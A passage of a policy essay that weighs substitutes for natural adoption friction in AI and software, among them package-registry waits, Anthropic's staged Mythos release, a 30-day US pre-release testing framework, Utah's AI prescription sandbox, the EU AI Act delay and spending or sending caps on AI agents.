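Waiting also delays repairs. Most tools exempt security updates from the delay, but this works only if those updates can be identified. Maintainers often repair a flaw without announcing it, so that attackers don't learn of it before users have updated. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined Java packages and found 332 of these silent repairs. In 271 cases, the repaired version came out before the flaw appeared in the main public database. Until the flaw appeared there, an exemption for security updates would not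 have applied, because nothing marked the new version as one.

How much this matters depends on how fast people would have updated without the wait. In the same study, projects adopted 88% of the silent repairs only after the flaw became public. Even among projects with automatic update proposals, 31% of the adoptions came more than 90 days after release. Three more days would add little to such delays. The wait matters much more for the minority who update at once and whose systems are open to the internet.

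Attackers could also exploit an exemption for security fixes. Readers of Brockmeier's article pointed out that almost anyone can report a security flaw, so an attacker could invent one and present the malicious version as the fix. Another reader replied that a security report attracts attention, which an attacker wants to avoid. Both points seem right, and which matters more probably depends on whether anyone reads the report before the tools act on it.

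Package waits work as well as they do because the harm often starts within minutes, many companies earn money by looking for it, and a registry can withdraw a package for everyone at once. Few of the harms that AI agents could cause meet all of these conditions. When an agent ranks repair requests badly, no company is scanning the rankings, so waiting a week before using the agent would reveal nothing.

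### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

An AI developer can choose to release a model to a few users first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave selected organisations access to the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic alone decided who got access and for how long. The public waited about two months, until 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

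This gave defenders a head start over attackers, but only at the selected organisations. A small water company that wasn't on the list benefited only from fixes to software it shared with listed organisations.

The value of such a delay also depends on how soon competitors catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and judged that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. If so, Anthropic could have given defenders only about seven months by holding it back before another developer was likely to release something similar.

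### Thirty days for the US government

In the month Fable 5 launched, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, and any wait under the framework would end when the product launches.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again 19 days later, on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

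Thirty days is long enough to test whether a model can break into a computer network or give useful advice on making a weapon, but much too short to reveal harms that build up slowly. ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users took about a year to become widely known, and government testers with early access would almost certainly have missed it.

It is also hard to tell what the testers do with the time. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. There may be good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. But outsiders can't check whether the testing is serious or whether 19 days was the right length for Anthropic's withdrawal. The framework restores some of the inspection that buyers used to do if the tests are thorough, but otherwise it only adds delay.

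### Utah's first 250 prescriptions

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under relaxed rules while the authorities monitor it. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with long-term illnesses, without a doctor approving each one. Politico reported that the trial covered about 190 common medicines and excluded some riskier ones, such as drugs for pain and attention deficit disorder.

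Doctors were to review the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system could handle that class by itself. Utah's AI office decides who may enter a sandbox and can remove a company from it. State law limits a sandbox agreement to one year, with one possible extension of another year.

The limit on unsupervised use therefore ends when enough evidence is in, rather than on a set date. This is close to the cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, which rises as the regulator learns more. If few people use the system, the reviews take longer, and nobody has to guess in advance how long the limit should last.

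A rare but dangerous mistake could easily be absent from the first 250 renewals that doctors review. If the system makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 100, the chance that at least one appears among the 250 is about 92%. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is only 22%. A class with 50,000 renewals a year would then have about 50 dangerous mistakes, and the first 250 reviews would most likely have shown none. Later spot checks therefore matter at least as much as the first reviews. Doctors could also miss some mistakes in the renewals they review, for example if a patient had not mentioned a new symptom.

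Doctronic's trial is still much more informative than waiting for a committee to meet. It puts few people at risk at first, and the doctors learn from every early renewal. The results may not apply elsewhere, because a system that safely renews blood-pressure tablets in Utah could do worse with patients whose records are less complete.

### Europe delays the safeguard instead

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it postponed them by a year, to August 2028.

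In this case, the delay postpones the protection while companies can keep selling the systems. Systems already on the market when the rules start are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so a company that wants to avoid the requirements has a reason to launch early, as it had before the new product liability rules.

The European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late. This is a fair reason, since a company that has to guess what the law requires may waste a lot of money on the wrong paperwork. The Commission had suggested starting the rules once the standards and other support were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest start dates. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but apply even if the standards are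 poor. Only new legislation can change these dates, but the EU has now shown that it is willing to pass such legislation.

### Limits on what an agent may do

The last substitute is to limit what an agent already in use may spend, send, delete or change without asking. The user, the employer or the company that made the agent sets the limit, which lasts until one of them relaxes it.

Suppose the housing association's agent can send 1,000 letters a day, a fault makes one letter in five wrong, and nobody notices for ten days. The agent sends 2,000 wrong letters. If a cap lets it send only 20 a day without approval, it sends 40. Like the limit on investigations before Robodebt, the cap reduces the harm even if nobody understands the fault. It also makes the agent much less useful, so the association will want to raise it once the first few weeks have gone well. That is reasonable if somebody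 has read the letters, but otherwise the association has learned very little from those weeks.

A limit has to match the harm it is meant to prevent. A £50 limit on each purchase doesn't stop an agent from making a hundred purchases in an afternoon, so a limit on total daily spending is safer. For deletions, a backup that the agent can't change or delete protects better than a limit on the number of deletions, because one command can remove everything.

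Approval by a person is the more flexible limit, but also the weaker one. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes half a minute to review properly, the person needs an hour and 40 minutes a day to review them all. Most people will probably start approving requests without reading them, or choose to allow everything. It makes sense to ask only about actions that are expensive or hard to undo. Amazon's "controlled friction" similarly applied to the systems that directly affect customers.

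Attackers can work around fixed permissions as well. The latest version of npm stops packages from running code automatically during installation unless the user has allowed it. According to The Hacker News, the design of indexed-btree suggests that attackers are probably adapting by putting their code where the program itself will run it. The restriction is still useful because it blocks an easy method of attack, but attackers will use the remaining methods more.

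### Which functions the substitutes restore

Ordinary friction can protect people in five ways, and the table matches each to the measures that could replace it.

| What friction can do | Measures that can replace it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Delay use | Package waits, government access before release | Time for harms that take months or years to appear |
| Stagger adoption | Staged release, sandboxes | A reliable way for early users to warn later ones |
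| Make somebody inspect the product | Government access, sandboxes, approval of an agent's actions, the EU's high-risk rules once they apply | A test on each organisation's own cases |
| Cap the volume of decisions | Limits on what an agent may spend, send or change, and sandboxes at first | A limit that a hurried user can't simply raise |
| Keep the old method available | **None of them** | Staff who can still do the work without the AI |

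Patients in Utah can still ask a doctor to renew a prescription, but the trial doesn't require doctors' practices to keep enough staff for everyone to do so. The EU's human oversight rule requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system, but not that anyone be able to do its work after it stops. While adoption was slow, organisations kept the ability to do the work themselves without trying, because most of them were still using the old method.

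The housing association could have its staff rank one day's repair requests by hand each month and compare the results with the agent's. This would take about 12 days of ranking a year. It would keep staff in practice and provide the missing test of the agent on the association's own cases. But the exercise would be easy to cancel in a busy month, and after a year without a serious disagreement between the rankings, somebody would probably suggest dropping it.

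### Rules can be changed

A deliberate delay can be adjusted to the risk in ways that a slow committee's delay can't. GitHub can lengthen its three-day wait if attackers become more patient, and exempt urgent repairs. Utah can let a system go ahead with a class of medicine it handles well while the state keeps watching how it handles another class.

The same flexibility makes a rule easier to remove. The slowness of 66 English hospital trusts came from hundreds of separate committees, contracts and computer systems, so nobody could have ended it by persuading one minister. A rule comes from a particular authority, and the companies that lose money because of it know whom to lobby. They have a lot at stake and a clear case to make, while most of the people the rule will protect don't know that it will protect them. Lobbying doesn't explain every relaxation, though. A rule that does more harm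 than good should be removed, and the late standards in Europe were a real problem.

A voluntary delay is weaker still, because it depends on the developer's willingness to lose sales. Anthropic gave up two months of wider sales by restricting its release, and a developer that was further behind or had less money might not have done so. The government can use export controls to compel a delay, but those controls exist to keep technology from foreign rivals, and officials who use them for safety don't have to say what a developer must do to satisfy them.

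Some protection against this is possible. After the swine flu programme, Neustadt and Fineberg advised writing down in advance what evidence would change the plan, and the same can be done for delays. California's freeway restriction on Waymo has such a condition, since it lasts until the company shows that it has corrected the fault. Utah's count of 250 reviews is another, although a count is of little use unless somebody has also decided how many mistakes would be too many. No condition is public for the 30-day US framework. Authorities could also be required to publish any waiver of a delay and their reasons for it. This would not prevent a bad waiver, but it would make the loss of protection visible, as Surden noted the repeal of a law is, whereas people usually don't know when an agent has skipped a form.
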